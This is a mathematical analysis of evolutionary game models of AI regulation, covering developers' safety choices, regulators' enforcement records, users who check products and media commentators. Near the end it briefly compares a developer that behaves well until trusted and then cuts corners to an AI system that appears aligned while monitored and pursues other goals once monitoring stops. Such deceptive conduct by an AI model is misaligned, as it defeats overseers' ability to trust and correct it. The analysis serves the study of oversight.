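Users adopt false information in the third and fourth rows because having no information would leave them worse off than being misled. Similarly, when $\varepsilon$ is above zero in the basic game, unsafe AI is still better for users than none. In the fourth row, the government regulates without effect because its rewards and fines are too small to offset the cost of accuracy.

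Li and colleagues ran the equations from 64 starting points, with each of the three shares at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. When the fine equaled the reward (both 1, or both 2), every run ended with a government that regulated, firms that produced false information and users who ignored it. When the fine was ten times the reward, every run ended with a government that regulated, firms that produced true information and users who adopted it (the last row of the table). They concluded that neither regulation nor market incentives alone can curb misinformation, and that rewards, fines, reputation losses and users' incentives must together pass critical thresholds.

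The stability conditions support a weaker conclusion. The firm's incentives add up, so a large amount of one can replace another. In the successful run, the reward of 1 and the fine of 10 together exceeded the cost of true information, which was 10, so under regulation the firm did better by telling the truth even if no user adopted anything. Market incentives can also be enough without regulation. In the sixth row, the state with truthful firms, adopting users and no regulation is stable if returns and reputation outweigh the cost of true information and regulation is expensive.

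Heavy fines succeed in this model because the government never stops regulating. In those runs, $B_g + D_g$ was 11 and $C_3$ was 9, so the government was better off regulating whatever firms and users did. This would be equivalent to a negative enforcement cost in the three-player model, where the inspection problem would also disappear.

The assumption about $D_g$ is open to question. Li and colleagues described it as the loss a government suffers when misinformation spreads and public trust erodes, but in their model a government that does not regulate bears this loss even if every firm is truthful. If the loss arose only from false information, then with truthful firms and full adoption, regulating would bring the government $B_g + R_2 = 7$ at a cost of 9, so it would stop regulating. Firms would then go back to producing false information, because returns and reputation are worth only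 6 to a firm and true information costs 10, and the government would again have a reason to regulate.

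## Mathematical analysis: users who look at the regulator's record

### What a lax regulator loses

In the basic game, a regulator keeps its adoption income whether it enforces or not. Alalawi and colleagues changed this in the version of their game with conditional trust, where users either are discerning or decline every time. With the usual values, an encounter with a discerning user, who adopts only if the regulator's record shows that it enforces, has these payoffs:

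| Developer | Regulator | User's decision | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | enforces | adopts | $b_U = 4$ | $b_P - c_P = 3.5$ | $b_R - c_R = 3.5$ |
| safe | lax | declines | 0 | $-c_P = -0.5$ | 0 |
| unsafe | enforces | adopts | $\varepsilon b_U = 4\varepsilon$ | $b_P - u = 2.5$ | $b_R - c_R - v = 3$ |
| unsafe | lax | declines | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The preprint also adds the catch reward to the regulator's payoff in the third row. With the reward at zero, the effect of the record is easier to see.)

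The result changes because of the regulator's payoffs in the second and fourth rows. A lax regulator still saves the enforcement cost of 0.5, but it now gives up an adoption income of 4.

Let $x$ now stand for the share of discerning users, with $y$ and $z$ as before for safe developers and enforcing regulators. The three average advantages are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{being discerning rather than declining:} &\quad b_U\,z\,[\,y+\varepsilon(1-y)\,],\\
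\text{safe development:} &\quad uxz - c_P,\\
\text{enforcing:} &\quad b_R x - c_R - x(1-y)\,v.
\end{aligned}$$

The users' advantage has a new factor $z$, because discerning users and those who always decline behave the same way towards a lax regulator. The developers' advantage is the same as in the basic game. The regulators' advantage has a new term, $b_R x$, which is the only term that can make it positive.

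### When full cooperation is stable

In the full-cooperation state, a user who declines loses 4. A developer who turns unsafe saves the safety cost and pays the fine, so it loses $u - c_P = 1$. A regulator that becomes lax loses $b_R - c_R = 3.5$. The state is therefore stable if

$$u > c_P \quad\text{and}\quad b_R > c_R.$$

The risk factor does not appear in these conditions, so full cooperation can be stable even if unsafe AI would do great harm.

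The preprint omits this analysis, citing its similarity to the analysis of the catch reward. The two analyses use the same method but reach different results, because no catch reward can make full cooperation stable. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, gave the two conditions for a game with a fourth population of commentators. The payoffs in that game reduce to those above when the commentators report truthfully on regulators. Alalawi and colleagues wrote in the abstract of the journal version that conditional trust works if regulation does not cost too much, which under the second condition means no more than the regulator earns from adoption.

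Unlike a catch reward, discerning users give regulators a reason to enforce even when all developers are safe, which removes the cycle of enforcement and neglect. They also make heavier fines useful again. Doubling the fine from 1.5 to 3 lowers the value of $xz$ needed to make safe development the better choice from one third to one sixth, without giving regulators a reason to enforce less.

Alalawi and colleagues called such users essential for lasting trust. In their model, though, a government could achieve the same stability by paying regulators more than $c_R$ for each encounter in which they enforce, whether or not they catch anyone. The government would then have to observe whether regulators enforce, as discerning users do by reading the record.

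It takes fewer discerning users to make enforcement worthwhile for regulators than to make safety worthwhile for developers. If all developers are safe, regulators do better by enforcing once the share of discerning users exceeds $c_R/b_R$, or 12.5%. If all developers are unsafe, the cost of sanctions raises this threshold to $c_R/(b_R-v)$, about 14.3%. Developers do better by being safe only if more than a third of users are discerning, even when every regulator enforces.

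Alalawi and colleagues also considered an enforcement cost of 5, for technology so sophisticated that unsafe behaviour is hard to detect. The advantage of enforcing then lies between −5 and −1, so regulators become lax whatever the initial mix of strategies, and discerning users adopt nothing. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, this is worse for users than the basic game, in which they adopted unsafe AI and received a payoff of 2. The preprint's calculations for small populations also showed that conditional trust reduced adoption when the cost of regulation was high. A large enough catch reward could bring back enforcement, but only as part of a cycle, because at full cooperation a regulator would still lose 1 in every encounter.

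### Why the starting point matters

Low trust can persist under the same fines and costs that make full cooperation stable. When all regulators are lax, discerning users and users who always decline both get 0, so neither group displaces the other. The no-adoption state is therefore one end of a line of resting points where developers are unsafe, regulators are lax and nobody adopts, but the share of discerning users can take any value. Balabanova and colleagues found the same line in their game. As long as fewer than 14.3% of users are discerning, a regulator that starts to enforce earns less than its lax peers, so enforcement does not spread.

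Suppose that half of the developers are safe and 10% of the regulators enforce at the start, and that unsafe AI does net harm ($\varepsilon = -0.5$). The replicator equations then lead to different outcomes, depending on the share of discerning users:

- With 10%, enforcement dies out and adoption ends.
- With 20%, enforcement spreads at first, but safe development never pays with so few customers. Unsafe products drive the discerning users away, and enforcement collapses after them.
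- With 50%, the share of safe developers dips to just under 40%, then recovers, and the populations reach full cooperation.

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 instead, all three starting points lead to full cooperation. Users then gain even from unsafe AI, so their numbers keep growing as long as some regulators enforce. This growth eventually gives regulators a higher payoff from enforcing than from not enforcing.

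A temporary push can therefore be enough when AI is only mildly unsafe. Suppose almost all developers are unsafe and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. If 10% of users are discerning, a government has to get only 1.6% of regulators to enforce, and enforcement then spreads through copying. If 5% are discerning, it needs about 10% of regulators, and if 1% are, about 36%. The government could pay for this enforcement at first and stop once enough users had become discerning. A catch reward would also help. A reward of 2 lowers the share of discerning users needed to make enforcement worthwhile for regulators from 14.3% to 9.1%, and it does no harm at full cooperation because regulators then have nothing to catch.

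For harmful AI, a push on regulators alone can backfire. In one case, again with $\varepsilon = -0.5$, almost all developers start out unsafe, half of users are discerning and only a few regulators enforce. Enforcement spreads to about 39% of regulators, but the fine does not keep unsafe products off the market, so users who trust the enforcing regulators adopt harmful AI and then give up on it. By the time enforcement has died out, fewer than 1% of users are discerning, so the next attempt starts from a worse position.

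Full cooperation also depends on how many developers are safe. When every regulator enforces, discerning users play the role that adopting users play in the basic game, and the tipping point is the same saddle, with one third of users discerning and one third of developers safe. If only 20% of developers are safe, about 64% of users have to be discerning for the populations to reach full cooperation. A temporary subsidy that covered the safety cost would help by keeping developers safe until enough users were discerning.

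Chance can also move a society along the line of resting points. While all regulators are lax, nothing keeps the share of discerning users constant, so random copying may raise it above 14.3%. For mildly unsafe AI, a few enforcing regulators could then start a shift to full cooperation.

### Where the regulator's income comes from

The condition $b_R > c_R$ assumes that regulators earn money when users adopt. Balabanova and colleagues suggested that taxes on AI sales could fund regulation, or that governments could spend more on it as use grows. But neither arrangement is enough unless each regulator's income depends on its own record.

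If 100 regulators share the revenue from a national tax on AI sales equally and one becomes lax, discerning users decline the products it oversees, and total revenue falls by 1%. Every regulator loses 0.04, but the lax one saves 0.5, so it ends up 0.5 ahead of its peers and they copy it. A fixed budget has the same effect, because a regulator's income then doesn't depend on adoption. Enforcement dies out in both cases, as it did in the basic game.

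The model therefore fits a private auditor whose certificate helps sell a product and who loses business when buyers stop respecting the certificate. It fits an agency funded from general taxation poorly, unless the legislature ties the agency's budget to its performance.

### How accurate the record has to be

The record does not have to be very accurate. Suppose an enforcing regulator has a good record with probability $h$ and a lax one with probability $f$. If all users are discerning and all developers are safe, enforcing pays when

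$$b_R\,(h-f) > c_R.$$

With the usual values, the difference between $h$ and $f$ must exceed 12.5 percentage points. A record that was right only 60% of the time would be enough, since it would give a difference of 20 points. The payoffs of Balabanova and colleagues for commentators who do not investigate lead to the same condition, with $h = 1-p_w$ and $f = p_w$, where $p_w$ is the probability of a wrong report. If enforcement cost 2 instead of 0.5, however, the difference would have to exceed 50 points, and a record that was right 60% of the time would not be enough.

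Deliberate deception is more dangerous than random error. If a lax regulator could fake a perfect record at a cost of 0.2, through favourable publicity or tests designed to be passed, it would earn 3.8 while an honest enforcer earned 3.5. Lax regulators would spread, and discerning users would go on trusting them. Faking a good record therefore has to cost more than honest enforcement. Regulators whose pay depends on adoption have a strong incentive to look for cheaper ways to fake one.

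### Users who adopt without looking

No single game in the preprint lets users choose among unconditional trust, conditional trust and refusal. A derivation from the preprint's payoffs shows that offering all three changes the result.

Write $A = b_U[y+\varepsilon(1-y)]$ for the average payoff of a user who adopts unconditionally, and let $r$ be the cost of reading the record. The three options then pay

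| User's strategy | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| always adopts | $A$ |
| adopts only if the regulator enforces | $zA - r$ |
| always declines | 0 |

Since $z$ lies between 0 and 1, $zA$ lies between 0 and $A$. Whatever developers and regulators are doing at a given moment, either unconditional users or those who decline do at least as well as discerning users, even if the record is free. For example, if 60% of developers are safe, half of regulators enforce and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, unconditional users get 3.2 and discerning users get 1.6. If only 20% of developers are safe and $\varepsilon$ is −0.5, unconditional users lose 0.8, discerning users lose 0.4 and those who decline lose nothing.

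The regulator's record contains no information about the product, because the model matches developers and regulators at random. A product is exactly as likely to be safe under a lax regulator as under an enforcing one. Discerning users discipline regulators, which benefits everyone, but they gain no more from it than other users do. Being discerning therefore contributes to a public good, and users have a reason to leave it to others.

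At full cooperation, unconditional users get 4 and discerning users get $4-r$, where $r$ is the payoff they lose by checking the regulator's record. If $r=0$, the two tie, and chance alone decides which becomes more common. If $r>0$, discerning users become less common. Only they penalise a lax regulator, so when developers are safe, regulators do better by enforcing only while discerning users make up more than 12.5% of all users. If $r=0.1$ and the population starts with 99% discerning and 1% unconditional users, the discerning share falls to 12.5% after about 65 units of time. During this period every user adopts, every developer is safe and every regulator enforces, so these rates don't reveal the decline in discerning users.

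Below 12.5%, lax regulators start to spread. Discerning users then reject products overseen by lax regulators, most of which are still safe, and so fall further behind unconditional users. If $\varepsilon$ and $r$ are both positive, there is no catch reward, and some users adopt unconditionally at the start, then all users eventually do, because unconditional adoption always earns more than either alternative. This returns the game to the basic game, which ends with unsafe AI under lax regulators. Full cooperation can last a long time before then, but it is not stable.

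If $\varepsilon$ is below zero, the outcome is less certain. When developers turn unsafe, unconditional users suffer most, while discerning users mostly decline to adopt and lose little beyond the effort of reading the record. Discerning users may then become common enough to restart enforcement, but if users who always decline overtake them first, nobody adopts. The result depends on how many users of each kind and how many safe developers remain after the collapse.

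A published model shows a similar decline when the record concerns developers instead of regulators. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), users could pay for accurate media reports about which developers were safe. Once most developers were safe, users who adopted everything displaced those who paid for reports. Unsafe developers then spread, and paying for reports became worthwhile again. Users who paid for reports could recover because the reports were about the product, so reading them was sometimes the best choice.

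In the model by Bashir and colleagues, where users pay to check developers directly, unconditional adoption also does better than checking once developers are safe. This does no harm in that model because safe development remains stable whenever the fine exceeds the safety cost. This penalty is fixed, so no regulator can become lax when users stop checking.

Reading the record only occasionally would slow the decline. If every user read it one time in four and otherwise adopted without looking, a lax regulator would lose 1, a quarter of its adoption income, and save 0.5. Regulators would still do better by enforcing, and users would bear only a quarter of the reading cost. Perret and colleagues found that such occasional checking succeeds in many repeated games despite its cost, and they suggested extending it to costly information from third parties. But their players meet the same partner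 again and can respond to what they find. Here, users meet a new regulator in each encounter, so a user who never looks still saves the remaining cost.

Conditional trust becomes more robust if developers know which regulator they face and respond to it, like the companies in *Both Eyes Open*. This is arguably closer to practice, since a firm usually knows who audits it. If developers are safe under enforcing regulators and unsafe under lax ones, the record does predict the product. Discerning users then earn more than unconditional ones when

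$$-\varepsilon\,b_U\,(1-z) > r.$$

With $\varepsilon = -0.5$ and $r = 0.1$, conditional users become more common whenever more than 5% of regulators are lax. If the AI is unsafe but still useful, the left side of the inequality is negative, and unconditional users keep their advantage.

### What the preprint recommended

Alalawi and colleagues drew two main lessons for policy: make good regulation cheaper, and help users tell which AI systems have undergone it.

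They argued that evaluating the most advanced models is expensive because it takes expert staff and large amounts of computing power, which developers also compete for. They recommended that governments build their own capacity to assess large AI systems, citing the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute, and subsidise organisations that show promise in making regulation more effective. This advice rests on the condition $b_R > c_R$, which requires a regulator to gain more from adoption than it spends on enforcement. If enforcement costs 5 and adoption brings in 4, a subsidy of more than 1 per encounter would restore stability, but only if regulators received it for enforcing. A general grant would not restore stability, because it would raise the payoffs of lax and enforcing regulators equally. Shared testing facilities avoid this problem because a regulator benefits from them only when it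 runs tests.

Alalawi and colleagues proposed that governments and regulators inform users by publicising which evaluation methods are reliable. They also wanted a register of AI models, so that users could match each evaluation to a system. Regulators might also announce their tests in advance and later report how they dealt with unexpected findings. This would make a good record harder to fake, which supports the assumption that the record is accurate. Alalawi and colleagues also saw a role for academics and commentators in passing the information on, but did not model how the record reaches users.

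These proposals also assume that users will act on what they read. They would make the record easier to read, but in this model users have no private reason to prefer conditional to unconditional trust, even when reading the record takes no effort. Better information may therefore need to come with rules about who has to use it.

The payoffs suggest that purchasing rules could help sustain cooperation. Suppose the law required some buyers, such as public bodies, to adopt only AI overseen by an enforcing regulator, while all other users adopted unconditionally. The buyers bound by the rule could not drift into unconditional trust. If they made up more than 12.5% of users, full cooperation would be stable. If they made up more than 25%, regulators would get a higher payoff from enforcing than from being lax even when every developer was unsafe, so the rule could also move a society away from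 unsafe adoption under lax regulators. Alalawi and colleagues did not propose such a rule, but they singled out large enterprises that serve many other users as buyers who need reliable impressions of regulators' reputations.

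## Mathematical analysis: users who pay to check developers

A user who checks a product directly, unlike one who reads the regulator's record, has a private reason to do so, because the check can reveal that the product is harmful before the next use. This reason disappears if the user won't use the product again. Models of checking therefore follow the same user and developer over many rounds. In these models, trust means checking less often.

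### Trust between two players in the same position

Han and colleagues' 2020 model of trust uses a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players who cooperate get 1 each and two who defect get 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Checking what the partner did costs $k$, usually 0.25 per round. A relationship lasts 50 rounds on average.

Players who always cooperate or always defect never check. Tit-for-tat players cooperate first and then copy the partner's last move, so they pay for a check in every round. Trusting cooperators begin the same way, but once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three, they keep cooperating and check only one round in four. If they catch a defection, they return to tit-for-tat. Trust-based defectors, the fifth strategy, exploit trusting cooperators by cooperating until they have earned the partner's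 trust and then defecting.

Two trusting cooperators check in about 15 of the 50 rounds and earn 0.93 per round, while two tit-for-tat players earn 0.75. But trusting players risk betrayal, and they notice it only after about four rounds if they check one round in four, or about 21 rounds if they check one in 25.

Han and colleagues modelled 100 players who copy one another's strategies, with some randomness. Trusting cooperation was the most common strategy at checking costs up to about 0.3, and constant defection took over at high costs. Adding the two trust-based strategies usually raised cooperation. It lowered cooperation when the checking cost was low but trusting players rarely checked, because this let betrayers spread. Tit-for-tat players would have caught them.

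In relationships of 20 rounds, trusting cooperators did best at medium stakes. At very low stakes, cooperation was not worth the cost of checking. At very high stakes, a single betrayal gained so much that trust-based defectors dominated. Longer relationships widened the range of stakes at which trust survived.

Perret and colleagues extended the model to other games and to players who make mistakes. In coordination games, players who always cooperate do well without checking anyone, so trust added little unless players sometimes defected by accident. One accidental defection can start a long series of retaliations between tit-for-tat players, but a trusting player often misses the defection and keeps cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trust raised cooperation most when 2–3% of moves were mistakes.

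*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) argues that earlier research had not directly tested whether trust reduces checking in everyday chatbot use, where a user can quickly compare an answer with another source or ask for a new one. If people check out of habit, frequent checking is poor evidence of distrust, which is an objection to defining trust as infrequent checking. The models' results about safe development would still hold, because they depend on how often users check and not on why.

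### Five kinds of user

In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir and colleagues model a user and a developer who meet for $r$ rounds. The developer is either safe in every round or unsafe in every round, and an unsafe developer pays the fine $u$ whenever the user adopts.

Users can always adopt, never adopt or follow one of three checking strategies:

- Tit-for-tat users adopt in the first round and check every round. They adopt again only if the developer was safe the last time.
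- Trusting users start in the same way, but check only one round in four after three safe rounds in a row.
- Distrusting users play tit-for-tat until they have seen three unsafe rounds in a row, then stay away and check one round in four in case the developer has improved.

Over ten rounds, a trusting user with a safe developer checks 47.5% of the time on average, and so does a distrusting user with an unsafe developer. This fraction is $m$ in the average payoffs per round below, with numerical values for $b_U = b_P = 4$, $c_P = 0.5$, $r = 10$, $\varepsilon = -0.2$, a checking cost of 0.1 and no fine.

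| User | User gets from safe developer | User gets from unsafe developer | Safe developer gets | Unsafe developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always adopts | $b_U = 4$ | $\varepsilon b_U = -0.8$ | $b_P - c_P = 3.5$ | $b_P - u = 4$ |
| never adopts | 0 | 0 | $-c_P = -0.5$ | 0 |
| tit-for-tat | $b_U - k = 3.9$ | $\varepsilon b_U/r - k = -0.18$ | $b_P - c_P = 3.5$ | $(b_P-u)/r = 0.4$ |
| trusting | $b_U - mk = 3.95$ | $\varepsilon b_U/r - k = -0.18$ | $b_P - c_P = 3.5$ | $(b_P-u)/r = 0.4$ |
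| distrusting | $b_U - k = 3.9$ | $\varepsilon b_U/r - mk = -0.13$ | $b_P - c_P = 3.5$ | $(b_P-u)/r = 0.4$ |

A user who checks buys from an unsafe developer once and then leaves. The developer earns 4 in the first round and nothing in the next nine, an average of 0.4 per round. Building safely would have earned it 3.5 in every round, so being unsafe gains it 0.5 in the first round but loses it 3.5 in each of the other nine.

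Let $x$ be the share of users who always adopt and $w$ the share who use any of the checking strategies. The average advantage of safe development is

$$ux + \left[b_P - \frac{b_P-u}{r}\right]w - c_P.$$

Without a fine, this becomes $3.6w - 0.5$, so safe development pays once about 14% of users check.

### The three stable outcomes

The test of changing one player's choice at a time gives the same three stable states that Bashir and colleagues found.

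| Stable state | Condition |
|---|---|
| nobody adopts, developers are unsafe | $\varepsilon < 0$ |
| everyone adopts, developers are unsafe | $\varepsilon > 0$ and $u < c_P$ |
| everyone adopts, developers are safe | $u > c_P$ |

Nobody checks in any of them, and the conditions are the same for any positive checking cost.

If unsafe AI still benefits users ($\varepsilon > 0$), always adopting beats the other four strategies whatever developers do. Users stop checking, and the fine alone determines whether developers are safe. If unsafe AI does net harm and the fine exceeds the safety cost, both adoption of safe AI and no adoption are stable, and which one the population reaches depends on where it starts.

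Bashir and colleagues also gave stability conditions for a mix of users in which a share $c_P/u$ always adopt and the remaining $1-c_P/u$ never do. However, the payoffs make this mix a saddle whenever it exists, so it is never stable. It is the same tipping point as in the basic game when every regulator enforces.

### Longer relationships make safety easier

Bashir and colleagues compared neighbouring states to see in which direction the populations move more easily, a property they called risk dominance. Against a checking user, their condition for developers to drift from safe to unsafe is

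$$b_P(1-r) + r\,c_P > u.$$

The paper says that longer interactions make cooperation harder to sustain without sufficient penalties, but the inequality implies the opposite. With the usual values, the left side is 0.5 for a single round, −3 for two rounds and −31 for ten. A fine cannot be negative, so with two or more rounds, a checking user makes safe development the better choice even without a fine. The comment would be right only if safe development cost more than the revenue from a sale, and then no safe developer could make a profit.

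Longer relationships also reduce the share of checking users needed to make safety profitable for developers. Without a fine, this share is 25% for two rounds and 14% for ten, and it approaches 12.5% in very long relationships. This agrees with the 2020 model, where longer relationships also favoured trust.

The five conditions for developers in that comparison follow from the payoffs, but the six for users do not.

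| Users switch from | to | Developers | Printed condition | Condition from the payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always adopting | never adopting | safe | $b_U > 0$ | $b_U < 0$ |
| always adopting | tit-for-tat | safe | $k > 0$ | $k < 0$ |
| tit-for-tat | trusting | safe | $k[r-(r-\theta)p] < \theta c_P$ | always, if $k > 0$ |
| always adopting | never adopting | unsafe | $\varepsilon b_U > 0$ | $\varepsilon b_U < 0$ |
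| always adopting | tit-for-tat | unsafe | $rk > \varepsilon b_U(1-r)$ | $rk < \varepsilon b_U(1-r)$ |
| tit-for-tat | distrusting | unsafe | $k[r-(r-\theta)p] < \theta c_P$ | always, if $k > 0$ |

(Here $\theta$ is the run of three rounds after which a user checks less often, and $p$ is the one-in-four chance of a check from then on.)

Four of the printed conditions have the inequality reversed. The other two include the safety cost, which users never pay. They imply that tit-for-tat beats trust once a check costs more than about 0.18, even though a trusting user gets the same product with fewer checks.

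The errors affect one of the paper's conclusions. A positive checking cost ($k > 0$) gives users of safe AI a reason to stop monitoring, but Bashir and colleagues inferred from it that users naturally prefer basic monitoring. The three stable states don't depend on these conditions.

### Checking when the fine is too small

Suppose unsafe AI does net harm and the fine is lower than the safety cost. Among the states in which all users behave alike and all developers behave alike, the only stable one is where no users adopt AI. The populations can still keep cycling through mostly safe development.

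If there is no fine and almost all users adopt without checking developers, unsafe developers earn more and spread. Users who check then do better than other users because they leave after one bad round. As their numbers grow, safe development becomes profitable again. Once most developers are safe, checking is again a waste of money, and users stop checking.

If $y$ is the share of safe developers, always adopting and trusting earn the same when

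$$1-y = \frac{mk}{H-k+mk}, \qquad H = -\varepsilon b_U\,\frac{r-1}{r}.$$

$H$ is the harm per round that a user avoids by leaving after the first round. In the example, $H$ is 0.72 and the unsafe share is 7%. Averaged over a full cycle, about 93% of developers are safe and about 14% of users are trusting users who still check, by the same argument as for the cycle of enforcement and neglect. The other users always adopt.

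Doubling the checking cost to 0.2 lowers average safety to about 85%. Average safety rises when unsafe AI is more harmful, because users have more to gain from catching unsafe developers. With $\varepsilon = -0.5$ and the original checking cost, 97% of developers are safe on average.

The fine has no effect on average safety until it reaches the safety cost. Raising it from zero to 0.4 cuts the average share of checking users from 14% to 3%, while the share of safe developers stays at 93%. Higher penalties in the inspection game likewise reduce inspection without changing the average crime rate. In the model of Bashir and colleagues, users are the inspectors, and their reward is the harm they avoid. In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) found that chance eventually ends the inspection game's cycle in finite populations,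 and that high penalties then make crime more likely to die out. In Bashir and colleagues' model, a fine above 0.5 is enough to end the cycle, because developers then do better by being safe even when nobody checks.

Bashir and colleagues ruled out every equilibrium that combines users who always adopt with users who check. Their argument does not hold when $\varepsilon$ is negative and the fine is below the safety cost, and their own calculations seem to show such a combination. The populations cycled when the fine was 0.1, the checking cost was 0.5 and all strategies were equally common at the start. Users who always adopted were often the most common, but distrusting users displaced them from time to time.

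The paper linked these cycles to a mix of users who always adopt and users who never adopt, but that mix cannot exist when the fine is below the safety cost. A mix of always adopting and distrusting users fits the cycles better. Based on the payoffs, the share of safe developers in that mix would cycle around 49%. When Bashir and colleagues raised the checking cost to 1, adoption collapsed.

Even at 93% average safety, the cycle may include periods when most developers are unsafe. A bad enough period can drive users away permanently, because the state in which no users adopt remains stable throughout.

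The recovery also relies on the assumption that users who never check notice they are doing worse than users who check, and copy them. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) drops this assumption. In its model, users can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or pay to verify it, and they learn the truth about the AI only by verifying. Accepting an answer unchecked gives them a noisier signal that is biased towards optimism. If users of unsafe AI learned this way, checking could stay rare long after unsafe developers had spread.

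### Checking when the fine is large enough

With a fine of 1, safe adoption is stable, but when $\varepsilon = -0.2$ the populations may still end up with no adoption. Checking users make this less likely, because each of them adds much more to the advantage of safe development than a user who always adopts. That advantage is now $x + 3.7w - 0.5$.

Suppose 30% of users always adopt and the rest never do. Safe development earns 0.2 less than unsafe development, so it becomes less common. If a third of those adopters became checking users, 20% of all users would always adopt and 10% would check. Safe development would then earn 0.07 more than unsafe development and would spread, even though 70% of users still never adopted.

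Checking also makes it less risky to try AI when few developers are safe. A user who always adopts does better than one who never does only if more than 17% of developers are safe. For a distrusting user with a checking cost of 0.1, 3% is enough. If a check costs 1, the figure rises to 16%, and checking offers hardly any protection. (Bashir and colleagues also found that trust-based strategies raised adoption in simulations with chance.)

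### Is either enough alone?

Bashir and colleagues concluded that neither regulation alone nor blind user trust is sufficient. They are right about blind trust, because if all users adopt without checking and there is no fine, an unsafe developer earns 4 and a safe one earns 3.5.

In the model, regulation alone can be enough for safe development. When unsafe AI still benefits users, a fine above the safety cost leads to safe development from any starting mix of strategies, whether or not users check developers. When unsafe AI harms users on balance, the same fine keeps development safe once most users have adopted AI, but checking may be needed to reach that level of adoption. Checking without a fine can also keep most developers compliant with safety on average, though unsafe development keeps recurring.

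These results rest on a favourable assumption about regulation, that unsafe developers are always fined. If regulators enforced in only 40% of encounters, a fine of 1 would cost an unsafe developer 0.4 on average, less than the 0.5 it saves by being unsafe. The model also leaves out the possibility that regulators stop enforcing when violations become rare, as they do in the three-population game with a catch reward.

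Another weakness of *Trust or Check?* is that it has no counterpart of the trust-based defector, which would be a developer that behaves well until users trust it and then cuts corners. Han and colleagues had already shown how much damage this strategy can do. Perret and colleagues compared it to an AI system that appears aligned with human goals while people monitor it closely and pursues other goals once they stop.

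The payoffs indicate that frequent checks would deter such a developer even without a fine. Suppose it builds safely for three rounds, gains the user's trust, then builds unsafely for the remaining seven. If the user checks one round in four and there is no fine, they catch the developer soon enough that it averages 2.4 per round, well below the 3.5 for staying safe. If they check only one round in 25, it averages 3.54, slightly more than by staying safe. A fine of 1 would reduce this to 2.9.

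Bashir and colleagues recommended greater transparency, standardised documentation and accessible audits to make checking cheaper. The case for this advice is stronger if regulators depend on users to find violations. Suppose a developer paid the fine only after a user had checked its product and reported a violation. Users who always adopt without checking would report nothing, so an unsafe developer would again earn 4 from them while a safe one earned 3.5. Safe adoption without checking would therefore be unstable however large the fine.

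## Mathematical analysis: users who rely on the media or on one another

Few people audit an AI product themselves or read a regulator's inspection reports. Most hear about products and regulators from journalists, academics, reviewers and other users. In the models described so far, the regulator's record was public and a user who paid for a check learned the truth. In practice, someone has to investigate first, which costs money. A source can save that money by guessing, as long as its guesses don't harm it.

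Balabanova and colleagues therefore modelled the sources of information as a separate population of commentators, who can be newspapers, academics or any other opinion leaders. In their March 2025 preprint, they analyse two versions of the resulting four-population game. Commentators investigate developers in Model I and regulators in Model II. In the final article, published online in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* in April 2026, they also have language models play the four roles.

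Users have two options in both versions. They follow the commentator's recommendation on whether to adopt, or they never adopt.

### Why investigate when guessing is free

A commentator that investigates incurs a cost $c_I$ and always makes the right recommendation. One that guesses incurs no cost but is wrong with probability $p_w$. When a user follows the recommendation, the commentator gains $b_I$ in reputation if it was right and loses $c_w$ if it was wrong.

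| Commentator | User follows the recommendation | User never adopts |
|---|---|---|
| investigates | $b_I - c_I$ | $-c_I$ |
| guesses | $(1-p_w)\,b_I - p_w c_w$ | 0 |

With a share $x$ of users who follow recommendations, the average advantage of investigating is $x\,p_w(b_I+c_w) - c_I$. When all users do so, investigating pays if

$$c_I < p_w\,(b_I + c_w).$$

The right-hand side is how much guessing reduces the average payoff, since with probability $p_w$ the guesser misses the gain and also suffers the loss. Balabanova and colleagues set $p_w = 0.5$ and $c_w = 1$. With these values, the condition holds for an investigation cost of 0.5 if there is any positive reputational gain, but for a cost of 5 only if the gain is above 9.

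The preprint's list of parameters defines $p_w$ as the probability that a guess is wrong, but its description of the model defines it as the probability that a guess is right. The payoffs follow the first definition. The numerical results are the same under either, because $p_w$ is 0.5 throughout.

Whether investigation is worthwhile also depends on how many users follow recommendations. With a reputational gain of 4 and an investigation cost of 0.5, more than 20% of users must do so. The incentive to investigate is weaker when guesses are more accurate. If guesses were wrong only 10% of the time, the gain would have to exceed 4 to justify the same investigation cost.

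The condition compares investigating with guessing but leaves out the option of closing down. Suppose an investigation costs 5, a right report earns 4 and a wrong one costs 8. Investigating loses 1 and guessing loses 2 on average, so in the model all commentators come to investigate, at a loss. Penalties for errors, such as libel damages or public corrections, can make guessing unattractive, but they do not fund investigations. Investigating is profitable only if $b_I$ exceeds $c_I$.

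### Commentators who investigate developers

In Model I the recommendation concerns the product itself. The payoffs for a user who follows it, and for the developer, are these, with the usual values and $p_w = 0.5$:

| Commentator | Developer | User gets | Developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| investigates | safe | $b_U = 4$ | $b_P - c_P = 3.5$ |
| investigates | unsafe | 0 | 0 |
| guesses | safe | $(1-p_w)\,b_U = 2$ | $(1-p_w)\,b_P - c_P = 1.5$ |
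| guesses | unsafe | $p_w\,\varepsilon b_U = 2\varepsilon$ | $p_w b_P = 2$, or $p_w(b_P-u) = 1.25$ if the regulator enforces |

An unsafe developer under investigation sells nothing. It saves the safety cost and forgoes its whole income, a much harsher penalty than the fine of 1.5. The good state of Model I has investigating commentators, users who follow them, safe developers and lax regulators. It is stable if

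$$c_I < p_w\,(b_I+c_w) \quad\text{and}\quad b_P > c_P.$$

(In the text of the preprint, the state listed under these conditions has unsafe developers and enforcing regulators. That is a misprint, since both would gain by switching, and the preprint's own table of eigenvalues has the right state.)

The second condition asks very little. It holds for any product that a developer can build safely and still sell at a profit.

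Developers can respond even if only some commentators investigate. If $x$ is the share of users who follow recommendations, $n$ is the share of commentators who investigate, and regulators are lax, safe development has an average advantage of $4xn - 0.5$. This is positive when $xn$ exceeds 12.5%. For example, if half of users follow recommendations, just over a quarter of commentators need to investigate.

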